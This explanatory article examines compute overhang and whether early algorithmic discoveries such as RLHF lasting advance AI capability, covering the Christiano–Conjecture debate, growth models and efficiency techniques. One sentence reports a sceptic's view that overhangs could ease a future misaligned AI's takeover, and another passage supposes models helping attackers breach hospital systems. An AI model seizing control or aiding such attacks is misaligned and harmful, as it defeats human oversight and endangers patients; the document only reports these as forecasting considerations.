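# Compute overhang and whether algorithmic head starts in AI wash out

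## What a head start is and what "compute overhang" means

AI systems improve mainly because developers train them on more computing hardware and because researchers find better algorithms, training methods and data, which let the same hardware do more. The second kind of gain is called software progress or, more often, algorithmic progress. People in AI forecasting and AI safety have long disagreed about what happens when somebody makes such a gain early. Some think that hardware determines how fast AI improves and that other people would soon have found the idea anyway, so a lead of a few months changes little. Others think that developers can use a new idea immediately on existing machines, and that capability then jumps.

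A *head start* is how much earlier someone finds an idea than anyone would otherwise have found it. A head start *washes out* if capability at later dates is the same as it would have been without it. *Installed compute* is the AI-capable hardware already running on a given date. *Compute overhang* is the gap between what installed compute achieves with current software and what it could achieve with better software.

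### A safety method that also made models more useful

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's outputs, and further training pushes the model towards outputs like those they rated highly. Paul Christiano worked on the method at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020 as alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people want. He thought researchers needed a basic working solution before they could make much progress on harder problems. But a model that does what people want is also a better product, and OpenAI used RLHF in its chatbot ChatGPT, released in November 2022. If Christiano and his colleagues had the method working some months before anyone else would have, how different is AI two years later because of them?

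In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), Christiano guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI progress by only a few tenths of a percent while it lasted, and brought powerful AI closer by a few days. He called both figures wild guesses, though they are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. He argued that as AI became more useful, it became increasingly certain that someone would have done RLHF anyway. Imitation learning, in which a model trains on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. Safety researchers are also few, do not aim to speed up AI, and work in a field where each additional person working at the same time adds less.

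One detail in his history of the project supports his case. In mid-2017, before the transformer architecture that later models use had come out, he and Alec Radford, a colleague at OpenAI, tried the method on an older type of language model. No model they had was good enough for the method, and the prototype did not look promising enough to scale up.

Christiano's case for wash-out is about ideas and does not rely on chip supply. The fuller version given here is a reconstruction that adds hardware, which makes the argument stronger. The world's supply of compute at any date depends on chip factories, the plants that package chips with memory, and electric power. Companies plan these years ahead, so a new algorithm does not make a factory open sooner. Many teams also work on similar problems with similar machines, so if one team misses an idea, another will find it. Suppose a researcher finds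 in March what the field would have found in September. One or two teams can then spend the summer on something else, which saves the whole field little time. By October the world has the same chips it would have had and very nearly the same ideas, discovered in a different order.

Oliver Habryka, replying beneath the essay, thought Christiano's estimate was far too low. His best guess was that ChatGPT, by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation, amounted to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities, and he credited most of that to RLHF. He also did not accept that others would have done the work. No other capabilities lab except Anthropic had built its own RLHF pipeline between GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT, and ChatGPT, and he excluded Anthropic because many of its staff had come from the same group. He put that interval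 at a year and a half, but it was nearer two and a half years from GPT-3's release in mid-2020, which strengthens his argument. Christiano answered that the chat format and easy public access explained ChatGPT's success better than RLHF did, that training on good dialogues would have had much the same effect, and that the public would probably have caught on when GPT-4 came out.

Neither man's figure is based on a measurement. The disagreement still matters for the wash-out argument, which depends mainly on a fixed hardware schedule. If an early idea does bring in $10 billion, that money can buy chips, and the schedule is no longer fixed.

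### The overhang counterargument

A few weeks later the AI safety company Conjecture criticized Christiano's reasoning in *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023). It argued that markets pick up every good idea only under heavy competition. Few machine learning researchers work at the frontier, and before ChatGPT they felt little commercial pressure, so an idea that looks obvious to one of them may not occur to the rest. If every alignment researcher excused a contribution because others would soon make it, the contributions would add up.

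Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. Conjecture says the technique was known for a few years only to a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that runs on a language model. Once it became public, labs trained their models to reason this way and capabilities rose significantly. Conjecture says the delay "drastically" slowed progress but doesn't estimate by how much, and its curve showing the downstream effect of an early gain is hypothetical. The example does illustrate how much of a model's ability can go unused until people learn a technique that is very easy to apply.

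The counterargument can also be put in terms of hardware, though this too is a reconstruction, since Conjecture does not discuss chip supply. When somebody finds an idea, a great deal of compute is already running, so using the idea requires no new factory. A developer retrains a model with it on existing machines, and capability rises by however much the idea can get out of them, in the time a training run takes. Factories and power stations limit the amount of compute, but they don't determine how much capability developers get from it, so the jump can be large if current methods leave much of the hardware's potential unused.

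Both arguments can be right for a while. A compute overhang explains why capability leaps, and the leap may come in March instead of September. From September onwards, the world may look the same as it would have without the head start. Whether any of the head start remains two years later depends on whether the better model in March brought forward other ideas, or money for chips, that would otherwise have come later.

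### Effective compute and compute-equivalent gain

Researchers compare new ideas with new hardware by expressing both in the same unit. Suppose a lab has 1,000 units of compute for a training run, and the old method uses all of them to train a model that scores 60 on some test. A researcher then finds a method that reaches 60 with 250 units. The old method needs four times as much compute for the same result, so the new method's *compute-equivalent gain* is 4.

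The lab will probably run the new method on all 1,000 units instead of saving compute. It will get a model that scores, say, 70, which would have taken 4,000 units with the old method. *Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by software efficiency, so the lab now has 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 units of old-method compute without having added any chips. For this one idea, the compute overhang was a factor of 4 in compute, or ten points on the test.

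Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, gives the same definition in a post in its Gradient Updates newsletter, but calls the multiplier the "compute efficiency gain". The post also explains what the simple picture leaves out. The example above assumed that the new method was four times better at a score of 60 and still four times better at 70, so its line on a chart of capability against compute runs parallel to the old method's. If the new line is steeper, the gain grows with the size of the training run, and a figure for it means little unless the size is stated. The gain also depends on the test used, since developers can tune models to do well on a benchmark without a matching improvement in real work. The definition covers only training. Software can also reduce the compute needed to run a finished model, which requires a separate multiplier.

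The post gives a guess that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50 times, and warns that the guess might differ on another day. It also calls "algorithmic progress" a probable misnomer, because better data may account for most of the gain.

### Other things people call an overhang

"Overhang" came into AI forecasting with a different meaning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a "hardware overhang" in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), where he asked how quickly a machine of roughly human ability might become vastly more able. *Superintelligence 6*, from an online reading group on the book, summarises his model, in which intelligence grows at a rate equal to the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. Hardware could make the difficulty low, because a project might grow by orders of magnitude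 just by buying more machines. *Superintelligence 27*, on a later chapter, concludes that faster hardware progress means a larger overhang when machine intelligence arrives, and so a faster intelligence explosion afterwards.

*Hardware overhang*, an entry on the website of the forecasting research group AI Impacts, defines an overhang as a situation in which, by the time somebody writes the software for a powerful AI system, the world already has enough hardware to run many copies of it. For example, if a developer trains a model on 10,000 chips and one copy needs 10 chips to run, the training chips alone can run 1,000 copies on the day training ends. In the alternative AI Impacts describes, the software comes before the hardware is cheap, so the first powerful systems are expensive and stay rare.

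Critics have doubted that developers would let usable hardware sit idle. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* argues that a promising AI project would already be running near the limit of the hardware it could plausibly get, and that expecting otherwise assumes researchers would "leave money on the table". A commenter in the reading group also thought that any overhang had probably gone already, and would be a one-off in any case. Another suggested that an overhang could exist because systems below human level might be unable to use the extra resources at all, but conceded that the sudden ability to use them would then need explaining.

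This objection is fairly strong when the overhang consists of hardware that somebody could have bought. It is weaker for compute overhang in the software sense, because nobody could have applied a method that nobody had found. A more modest version still applies there, since if good ideas are valuable and easy to find, somebody has probably looked for them. Conjecture and Christiano disagree on this point.

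In a third usage, an overhang builds up when AI development pauses or slows while chip production continues. Hardware accumulates, and perhaps unused algorithms do too, which could allow a burst of progress when work resumes. Conjecture's post quotes a sceptic of slowing AI down who expected such overhangs to make it easier for a future misaligned AI to take over.

In a fourth sense, "compute overhang" means that developers could afford much larger training runs than they have attempted. *Taboo "compute overhang"*, a forum post from no later than April 2023, proposes this as the best candidate for a standard definition, but recommends that people avoid the term or define it each time. The writer had asked friends what it meant and got different answers, the most common being that enough hardware for human-level AI already exists.

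The writer calls that last notion useless because, with arbitrarily good methods, human-level AI would need very little hardware. A claim that hardware suffices is therefore uninformative unless the methods are specified. Compute overhang in the software sense has the same problem, since what the machines could achieve with better software depends on which software is meant. The practical choice is the software that researchers found some years later, which can be run on the old machines, or on the same amount of compute, to see what it achieves.

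Commenters on the post used the term in many different ways. One listed seven uses of their own, including the chance that a small group far from the frontier makes a breakthrough, the likelihood that researchers have missed easy gains, and the difference between the compute needed to build a system and to run it. Another proposed separating an overhang before AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level ability across the board) from an overhang after it. They first described the later overhang as a gap in compute, then corrected this to a gap in intelligence at a fixed amount of compute. A third described something close to the software sense, the possibility that one or a few easy insights would suddenly let somebody build AGI with far less compute than the largest training runs to date.

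The same event can eliminate an overhang in one sense and leave it in another. Suppose a lab that has been training on a tenth of the compute it could afford now uses all of it. This eliminates the overhang in the budget sense but not in the software sense, because an undiscovered method with a compute-equivalent gain of 4 would still multiply effective compute by 4, now on a run ten times as large.

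### Capability overhang

A similar phrase, "capability overhang", has been circulating in business and policy since early 2026, with varying meanings. OpenAI, in *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), defined it as the gap between what AI tools can do and what a typical user does with them. Fortune (2026) reported that Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, had repeatedly heard the concept at the World Economic Forum in Davos, as the gap between what AI can do and the value that organisations capture. Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, used it for the gap between people who take advantage of the tools and everybody else.

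OpenAI measured it by counting reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that a model generates while working towards an answer. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile used seven times as many as the median user. This compares users with one another and doesn't measure how much the tools could do at their best, and OpenAI grants that it is an imperfect proxy. People can close this gap, whatever its size, by adopting what already exists, without new methods or retraining.

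The distinction blurs when someone has to invent the better way of using a model, as with chain-of-thought prompting, and it also blurred in the dispute over RLHF. Christiano also defended his work by arguing that avoiding RLHF would itself create an overhang, because people would underestimate AI systems for longer and progress would be more abrupt once they noticed. Overhang here means a gap between what existing models can do and what people believe they can do. In the same passage he warned that holding back the scale of training now would mean faster scaling later from a lower level of spending, which is overhang in the budget sense. Conjecture replied that there is no clear line between removing an overhang and discovering new capabilities, so removing one early speeds AI up. This reply applies better to methods nobody has found yet than to abilities of released models that the public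 has not noticed.

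## What an early idea does to capability over time

Effective compute at time t is E(t) = A(t) × H(t), where A is software efficiency and H is hardware. When somebody finds a better method, A rises in one step. Chip makers keep raising H and other researchers keep raising A, as they would have without the new method. How long the head start lasts depends largely on what they do next.

Suppose a lab finds an idea today with a compute-equivalent gain of 3 that someone else would otherwise have found six months later. All other progress multiplies effective compute, E, by 9 a year, with hardware and the rest of software each contributing a factor of 3. Six months of other progress therefore multiplies E by √9 = 3, so the idea is worth exactly half a year of that progress. The example assumes that the lab can use the idea at once and that the gain is 3 at every scale of training, although some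 ideas help only in large runs.

The rates are illustrative but in a realistic range. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a yearly tripling of software efficiency in a rough calibration, and cites an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year. If software instead improves tenfold a year, which is the guess in Epoch AI's newsletter, ordinary progress is about 33-fold a year and the same idea is worth less than four months of it.

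### If someone else finds it anyway

Write E0 for effective compute today, before anyone has the idea.

| Month | Idea arrives at month six | Idea arrives today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | E0 | 3·E0 |
| 3 | 1.7·E0 | 5.2·E0 |
| just before 6 | 3·E0 | 9·E0 |
| 6 | 9·E0 | 9·E0 |
| 12 | 27·E0 | 27·E0 |

The lab had the gain early, but the other path caught up in one step at month six, when the idea arrived on its normal date. From then on the two paths are the same.

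The early path reaches every level between E0 and 9·E0 sooner than the other path, which makes its own jump at month six. It passes 2·E0 on the first day, while ordinary progress would have taken 3.8 months to get there. It reaches 6·E0 after 3.8 months, which is 2.2 months before the other path does. The time saved is greatest at 3·E0, where it is six months. On a logarithmic scale of capability, the saving falls linearly to zero at E0 and 9·E0, so it averages three months over the whole range. The early path reaches levels above 9·E0 no sooner than the other path.

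The size of the idea also limits the time saved. If an idea multiplies E by only 1.2, finding it six months early makes each capability level arrive at most one month sooner, because ordinary progress multiplies E by 1.2 in one month.

In the comments under *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano writes that the public would have caught on by GPT-4's release anyway. On this view, ChatGPT produced a temporary head start in public awareness, not in effective compute. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT, so on his account the head start was short. However, companies made investment decisions during those months, and a calculation about awareness alone leaves those out.

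An algorithmic head start can also wash out without anyone else finding the same idea. Cunningham and colleagues point out that some parts of the software have a natural ceiling, such as kernels, the low-level code that does the arithmetic on a chip. If kernels run at 50% efficiency, better code can at most double their speed. Suppose one lab gets the whole doubling today with a clever rewrite, while engineers elsewhere get there through a dozen small fixes over the next year. Both reach 100% efficiency, so the lead from the rewrite is gone within a year, even if nobody else would ever have thought of it.

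### What the other researchers do instead

In the pure loan case, the people who would have found the idea at month six do nothing useful with the time they save. If they instead use that time to find another idea, the early path is still ahead after month six.

The size of the gain depends on how much research effort the early discovery frees. In a field of 20 equal teams, if one team would have spent six months on the idea, the discovery frees 0.3 months of the whole field's research, or about nine days. If software improves threefold each year, nine extra days of research leave A about 3% higher than it would have been. This is close to Christiano's picture, in which a few researchers with a lead of some months save the world a few days.

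If five of the 20 teams were working towards the same idea, an early discovery frees 1.5 months of the field's research and leaves A about 15% higher. This is a problem for the wash-out argument, because the main reason to think an idea would have come soon anyway is that many teams were looking for it, and the more teams were looking, the more effort its early discovery frees. But if the lab keeps the idea secret, the other teams keep searching and the discovery frees only the lab's own staff.

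An early discovery can also slow the field down. Suppose the lab's best people spend the next year debugging the new method and scaling it up. Without the early discovery, they would have found a different improvement at month six, worth 1.5x, which the example counts as part of ordinary progress. Because they are busy, they find it at month twelve. Between those dates, effective compute is a third lower than it would have been without the head start. Economists call this crowding out. It is most plausible where progress is limited by a few specialists or a fixed budget of experiments, and less so where a success brings in new people.

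### When ideas get harder to find

So far the example has treated ideas as separate items, each with its own date. Growth economists usually treat them as a stock that research adds to, and ask how the size of the stock affects the next addition. The standard equation comes from Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Earlier models implied that a larger research effort makes an economy grow permanently faster, and Jones argued that the record of the industrialised countries contradicts this. Cunningham and colleagues apply his equation to AI, as do Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. With A as software efficiency and R as research input, it is

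dA/dt = θ·R^λ·A^(1−β)

Here θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes the effect of more people working at the same time. If λ is below 1, doubling R less than doubles the rate of discovery, for instance because researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, a given research effort raises A by the same percentage each year, however advanced the software already is. If β is positive, that percentage falls as A rises.

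Now let the lab's early discovery lift software efficiency to A′, three times A, and let R grow on its own, unaffected by the discovery. Nobody has to rediscover the idea in this version. The field simply goes on searching from a higher starting point. Multiplying both sides of the equation by β·A^(β−1) gives

β·A^(β−1)·dA/dt = β·θ·R^λ

The left side is the rate of change of A^β, and A no longer appears on the right. So A^β and A′^β rise by the same amount in any period, and the difference between them stays constant. As a fraction of A^β, the difference shrinks at the rate at which A^β grows, which is β·g, where g is the growth rate of A. For a discovery that multiplies software efficiency by G, and with t in years,

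(A′^β − A^β) / A^β = (G^β − 1)·e^(−β·g·t)

Suppose β = 1 and software triples every year, so that A goes 1, 3, 9, 27. The early path starts at 3 and adds the same amounts (2, then 6, then 18), giving 3, 5, 11, 29. The lead falls from 3x to 1.67x after one year, 1.22x after two and 1.07x after three. It reaches 2x after about 7.6 months and 1.5x after about 15. The early path improves by only 67% in its first year, instead of tripling, because the field has already made the equivalent of a year's software gains and the remaining ones are harder to find.

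Other parameter values change the speed of the decay a good deal:

| β | Yearly software growth | Months until a 3x lead falls to 2x | Months until it falls to 1.5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3x | 12.4 | 25.8 |
| 1 | 3x | 7.6 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 3x | 5.4 | 10.1 |
| 1 | 10x | 3.6 | 7.2 |

A lead of a given size lasts less time when the field grows faster, as in the bottom row, because the field gains the same amount of capability sooner.

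When β is 0, the early path stays three times ahead. Because E grows ninefold a year, the early path reaches every later level six months sooner. Even in this case, the most favourable one without feedback, compounding widens the absolute gap between the two paths but doesn't increase the six-month gain.

The decay follows from a general result in growth theory. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* gives the long-run growth rate as the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. In the notation used here, A grows in the long run at λ/β times the growth rate of R. A single early discovery changes neither λ/β nor the growth rate of R, so it cannot change the long-run growth rate of A. If β is above 0, its effect on the level of A also disappears.

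These parameter values are illustrative, and the direction of the effect is more trustworthy than the 7.6-month figure. The value β = 1 happens to be close to the 1.01 that Chan and colleagues get by averaging estimates from three subfields of AI, but those estimates are very uncertain. They also warn that economists have checked equations of this kind against growth of a few percent a year, which is far slower than a yearly tripling.

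### When the lead itself speeds up research

The decay depends on R growing on its own. In practice a better model can attract investment, make experiments cheaper or do some of the research itself. To include this, let R rise in proportion to A^ε, on top of whatever growth it has independently. The exponent ε measures the response: if ε is 0.5, quadrupling software efficiency doubles research input. Putting this into the equation, with S for the part of R that grows on its own, gives a growth rate for A of

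(1/A)·dA/dt = θ·S^λ·A^(λ·ε−β)

Suppose the early path is ahead by a small fraction δ, so that A′ = A·(1 + δ). Its growth rate is then (1 + δ)^(λ·ε−β) times the other path's, or approximately 1 + (λ·ε − β)·δ. The lead δ therefore changes at a proportional rate of (λ·ε − β)·g. It shrinks if λ·ε is less than β, stays the same if they are equal, and grows if λ·ε is greater.

If λ and β both equal 1 and research doesn't respond at all (ε = 0), a 10% lead shrinks to 3.3% by the time software efficiency has tripled. Over the same tripling, the lead shrinks to 5.8% at ε = 0.5, stays at 10% at ε = 1, and grows to about 17% at ε = 1.5.

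The same condition determines whether AI progress shows what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration, in which the growth rate of software rises with its level while outside inputs stay constant. A path that is ahead then grows faster than one that is behind, so even a small head start widens instead of washing out. Chan and colleagues consider full automation of AI research, where the number of automated researchers is proportional to A. Then ε is 1 and the condition becomes λ greater than β. The ratio λ/β is the returns to software R&D, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Published estimates of this ratio fall on both sides of 1, and Cunningham and colleagues' rough calibration puts the whole feedback loop below the threshold for now.

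The size of ε is hard to estimate, even for a single channel such as experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same machines. A sceptic can answer that the experiments that matter are those near the size of the largest training runs, and better software doesn't let a lab run more of them. Forethought replies that the number of such experiments a lab can run has fallen over the past ten years, because the largest runs grew much faster than the world's supply of compute, yet algorithmic progress did not slow down. The reply is reasonable but not decisive, because the number of researchers grew over the same period, which could have hidden a slowdown.

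Even if extra capability speeds up research strongly at first, that effect may not last. If researchers and compute can only partly replace each other, and compute stays fixed, then adding researchers speeds up progress only up to a ceiling. Forethought estimates that research could go at most about 6 times faster than today if substitutability is the same as in US manufacturing. Under the weaker bottleneck that its author considers the lower end of the likely range for AI research, it could go about 30 times faster. The manufacturing figures come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, so applying them to millions of automated researchers is a long extrapolation. Near any such ceiling, extra capability hardly increases research speed, so ε falls towards 0 and a lead that had been growing begins to fade.

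An early idea can also affect capability by attracting investment. A commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* guessed that 2–5% more total investment in AI would bring AGI one to two weeks closer, depending on how fast investment was already growing, how much of that growth would have happened anyway, and how quickly returns diminish. These factors correspond roughly to the growth of S, the size of ε and the exponents λ and β, so the guess is an informal version of the same calculation.

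### Why a temporary lead can still matter

In every case so far, the idea multiplies effective compute by 3 on the first day. After two years, the remaining lead can range from nothing, if someone else would have found the idea at month six, to more than the original lead, if research responds strongly enough. How quickly a gain arrives and how long it lasts are therefore separate questions. A gain may be temporary even if a lab can apply the idea immediately to machines it already owns, and a jump may have been large or harmful even if capability later returned to its old trend.

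The harm or benefit of a pure loan depends on which levels of capability matter. The head start brings the field to 3·E0 six months sooner, but it doesn't bring the field to 20·E0 any sooner. Suppose the important level is unknown and equally likely to lie anywhere, on a logarithmic scale, among the levels the field will cross in the next three years. E rises by a factor of 2,187 in that time, or seven triplings. The loan saves an average of three months over the first two triplings and nothing over the other five, so the expected saving is six-sevenths of a month, or about 26 days.

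That average obscures a small chance of a large effect. Suppose models at 3·E0 can help attackers break into hospital computer systems, and hospitals will finish upgrading their defences at month four. Without the head start, such models appear at month six, two months after the upgrades are finished. With it, they appear today, and the hospitals are exposed for four months. A year later, effective compute would be the same in both cases.

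The exposure is worse where the defence depends on slow physical work. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture, distribute and administer a vaccine. They are considering a much faster and longer acceleration than one early idea would cause, but the same reasoning applies on a smaller scale, because a head start makes the threat arrive sooner without speeding up factories or clinics. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that sudden gains in capability leave less time for technical and social safeguards, and that the cost of adjusting, in labour markets for example, plausibly rises with the speed of change.

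Some thresholds can also turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. If models become useful research assistants at 3·E0, ε is close to 0 below that level and rises above it. Researchers on the early path then get six months of help from models before those on the other path get any. They still use what they find with that help after month six, when the original idea would have arrived anyway.

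## How a new idea raises capability on machines already installed

How much a new idea raises effective compute, and how soon, depends on which of a lab's activities it improves. The calculations above assume that the gain arrives on the day someone finds the idea. Labs use their chips mainly to run finished models for customers (inference), to run experiments and other research, and to carry out the final training runs that produce the models they release.

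OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and inference in 2025, after giving research a larger share in 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that final training runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. Using the documents that two smaller Chinese developers filed when they went public, they calculate shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. Final runs probably account for a somewhat higher share of the calculation than of the spending, because experiments waste more chip time.

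A lab with 100,000 chips split in roughly these proportions would have 50,000 serving customers, 45,000 doing research and 5,000 doing final training runs. A new idea could make the lab's current model cheaper to run, or improve either that model or the next one. It could also give the lab a reason to move chips from other work into training.

### Running the same model more cheaply

Engineers can often make a finished model run faster without changing what it has learned. One way is to write better code for attention, the operation that relates each word in a text to the others. FlashAttention, a widely used example, does the same calculation in a different order, so the chip spends less time fetching data from its slower memory. Engineers can also store the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training, less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at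 16 bits per parameter and 70 gigabytes at 8 bits, so the 8-bit version fits on one 80-gigabyte Nvidia H100 chip instead of two. With speculative decoding, a small model drafts the next few words and the large model checks them all in one pass, which is faster than having the large model write them one at a time, provided most of the drafts are right.

None of this requires a training run, so most of the delay is the time engineers need to write and test the code. Testing matters most for lower precision, because rounding a model's numbers can make its answers worse.

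If these changes double the speed, the example lab can serve the same customers with 25,000 chips. That frees another 25,000, five times as many as it uses for final training runs. The lab can use them to run more copies of the model, which gives more answers of the same quality, or to let the model work longer on each question, which can make the answers better. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes a case where a model wrote 100 solutions to each maths problem and a fine-tuned copy of it picked the most promising one. This took about 200 times as much compute per question and raised the score by more than a 26-fold larger training run would have. If every doubling of compute per question helped equally, one doubling would improve the score as much as using at least 1.5 times as much training compute.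 This is a crude estimate from one result on one benchmark.

Memory often limits the savings before arithmetic does. While a model writes, the chip stores a record of the conversation so far in the key-value cache. A small model might have 7 billion parameters and 32 layers, with 32 attention heads in each layer, and each head stores two lists of 128 numbers for every token. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes about half a megabyte per token, or 52 gigabytes for a conversation of 100,000 tokens. The parameters take another 14 gigabytes, so an 80-gigabyte chip has room for only one such conversation at a time, however fast it calculates.

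Multi-query attention lets all the heads in a layer share one pair of lists. This cuts the cache to 1.6 gigabytes, so about 40 conversations fit. However, developers normally have to build it into a model during training, so it does little for models already in service. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, notes that the method's benefits were not obvious when it came out in 2019, because people tested it mainly on small models with memory to spare. He estimates its compute-equivalent gain, which counts only training, at 1, meaning no gain.

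Fast code also tends to work on only one kind of chip. Programmers write much of it for Nvidia's chips, on a platform called CUDA. Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), an investor's survey of AI hardware, concludes that chips from start-ups are not ending CUDA's dominance. Anthropic rents chips designed by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. At the end of 2025, one Amazon site in Indiana gave it about 500,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). (An H100-equivalent is the peak computing power of one Nvidia H100.) That was around two fifths of Anthropic's compute, and a trick written in CUDA would not work there until somebody rewrote the code.

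Demand from users may also absorb the 25,000 spare chips. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) cites an informal estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve is growing 3- to 4-fold a year, while demand is growing about 10-fold. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that compute costs are falling steeply but usage is rising faster, and that even record capital spending doesn't buy enough compute to meet demand. In such a market, a lab that halves the cost of running its model will probably sell about twice as much of it. The gain then goes into wider use and revenue, and the lab's best model becomes no more capable unless managers hold back some of the chips.

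### Improving a model that is already trained

Developers can also improve a finished model. Davidson and colleagues reviewed five kinds of technique: giving the model tools such as a web browser, writing better prompts, writing programs that coordinate several copies of it, choosing among several answers, and preparing better data for fine-tuning, which is a short extra round of training. For each technique, they compared benchmark scores with and without it and converted the difference into a compute-equivalent gain.

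Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and worked from published results. These often showed only that a small model with the technique beat a larger one without it, which gives a lower bound on the gain. Toolformer, for example, has 6.7 billion parameters and can use a calculator, a search engine and other tools. It outscored GPT-3, which has 175 billion, on tests of factual knowledge, maths and dates. GPT-3 took about 20 times as much compute to train, so the gain is worth more than a 20-fold increase in training compute. Some of that gain may not come from the tools, since different groups trained the two models.

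Most of the techniques had a gain above 5, and some above 20. Five of them show how much the gains and costs varied:

| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | One-off cost, as a share of training compute | Cost of running, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toolformer | Over 20 on three kinds of question, none in translation | 0.1% | 1 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | About 9 on several benchmarks | None | Up to 10 |
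| Choosing among 100 solutions | Over 26 on a maths benchmark | 0.05% | 200 |
| LATS, an agent that tries out and revises its own code | Over 10 on a programming benchmark | None | About 80 |
| InstructGPT, OpenAI's early RLHF model | Over 3,900 at following instructions, none on many language benchmarks | 0.31% | 1 |

Gains of this kind can arrive quickly because they need little one-off computation compared with training the original model. Toolformer's fine-tuning took about 10^19 operations, and training the underlying model took about 1.5 × 10^22. An H100 running at 30% of its peak speed could do the fine-tuning in about nine hours and the original training in about nineteen months. People still have to think of the technique and gather the data, and Davidson and colleagues did not estimate what that takes.

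Most of these techniques help with a few kinds of task, whereas more ordinary training makes a model better at almost everything, so a gain of 3,900 doesn't mean that RLHF was worth 3,900 times as much compute in general. It is also unclear how much several techniques add when combined, so their gains can't simply be multiplied together. The measure fails when the plain model can't do a task at all. GPT-4 connected to laboratory equipment can carry out chemical syntheses, which no amount of extra text training would have let the plain model do.

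Comparable figures for recent models are scarce. Epoch AI's newsletter notes that existing estimates of software progress don't fully capture post-training, the work done on a model after its main training run, because developers publish too little about the compute it takes. The gain from a given technique also seems to change over time. When Davidson and colleagues repeated their estimate for chain-of-thought prompting with somewhat newer models, they found smaller gains. Developers have since built many of the techniques in the table into their products, so the 2023 figures are evidence of how much room for improvement there was then, but little evidence of how much remains.

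The potential gains on existing machines may be largest when a method is new. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei wrote that labs were still spending very little on the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models, and that spending $1 million instead of $100,000 was enough for huge gains. Amodei runs Anthropic, so he had seen such results from the inside, but he gives no measurements.

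In the table, the techniques that need no extra training have high running costs. An agent that uses 80 times as much compute per task can show what a model is capable of, but a lab whose chips are already busy can't offer it to every customer. Because one-off costs are low, many others can apply a technique once they know about it, and the original developer's head start may be short. Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers apply safeguards at capability levels below those they consider dangerous, because somebody may improve a model after its release.

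### Training a new model on the same cluster

Some ideas change how a model learns, so a lab must train a new model to benefit from them. Amodei wrote that every leading AI company regularly finds such improvements, often worth about 1.2x, sometimes about 2x, and occasionally about 10x. He wrote that companies typically use the whole saving to train a better model, as the lab with 1,000 units of compute did in the earlier example.

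At the ninefold yearly growth assumed in the previous section, the one-month limit on a 1.2x idea therefore applies to the most common kind of idea. If somebody else would have found the idea anyway, the limit is just under four months for a 2x idea and about twelve and a half months for a 10x idea, so only the rare 10x ideas could bring any level of capability forward by a year.

Amodei doesn't explain how companies measure these multipliers, and his essay argues for export controls on chips. Still, small experiments by Josephson and his colleagues found gains of a similar size. They trained a reduced version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 165 million parameters. They added FlashAttention, which speeds up training, and made two changes to the model's design. Together, the three had a compute-equivalent gain of about 3.5x, or roughly 1.5x each. Josephson thinks the field's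 largest gains came from ideas that help only at larger scale, so experiments on a model this small would miss them.

DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company released in December 2024, shows how much algorithms can change what a fixed set of machines can do. Josephson compares its final training run, which took 2.79 million chip-hours, with that of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took 30.84 million. A lab with 2,000 chips would need about two months for DeepSeek's run and 21 months for Meta's. DeepSeek's chips, H800s, also had slower memory and slower links between chips than Meta's H100s. Josephson credits several algorithmic changes, including lower-precision numbers in training and a design called mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only part of the model. The companies also used different data, so the algorithms may not account for the whole elevenfold difference.

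A method that reduces the compute needed for training may also depend on compute already used to train another model. In distillation, a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Epoch AI's newsletter cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT with only 3% of its training compute, but BERT had to be trained first. Distillation lets a lab that is behind catch up on modest hardware, but it does less for the lab with the strongest model.

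Even with a cluster ready, a new idea takes months to become a product. The lab has to test it, wait for or abandon any run already under way, train the new model, then fine-tune and check that model. By Amodei's dates, Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet two to five months before its release in June 2024. DeepSeek was quicker, training V3 that November and December and releasing it within weeks. Some runs also fail, and Amodei mentions models that needed more than one attempt.

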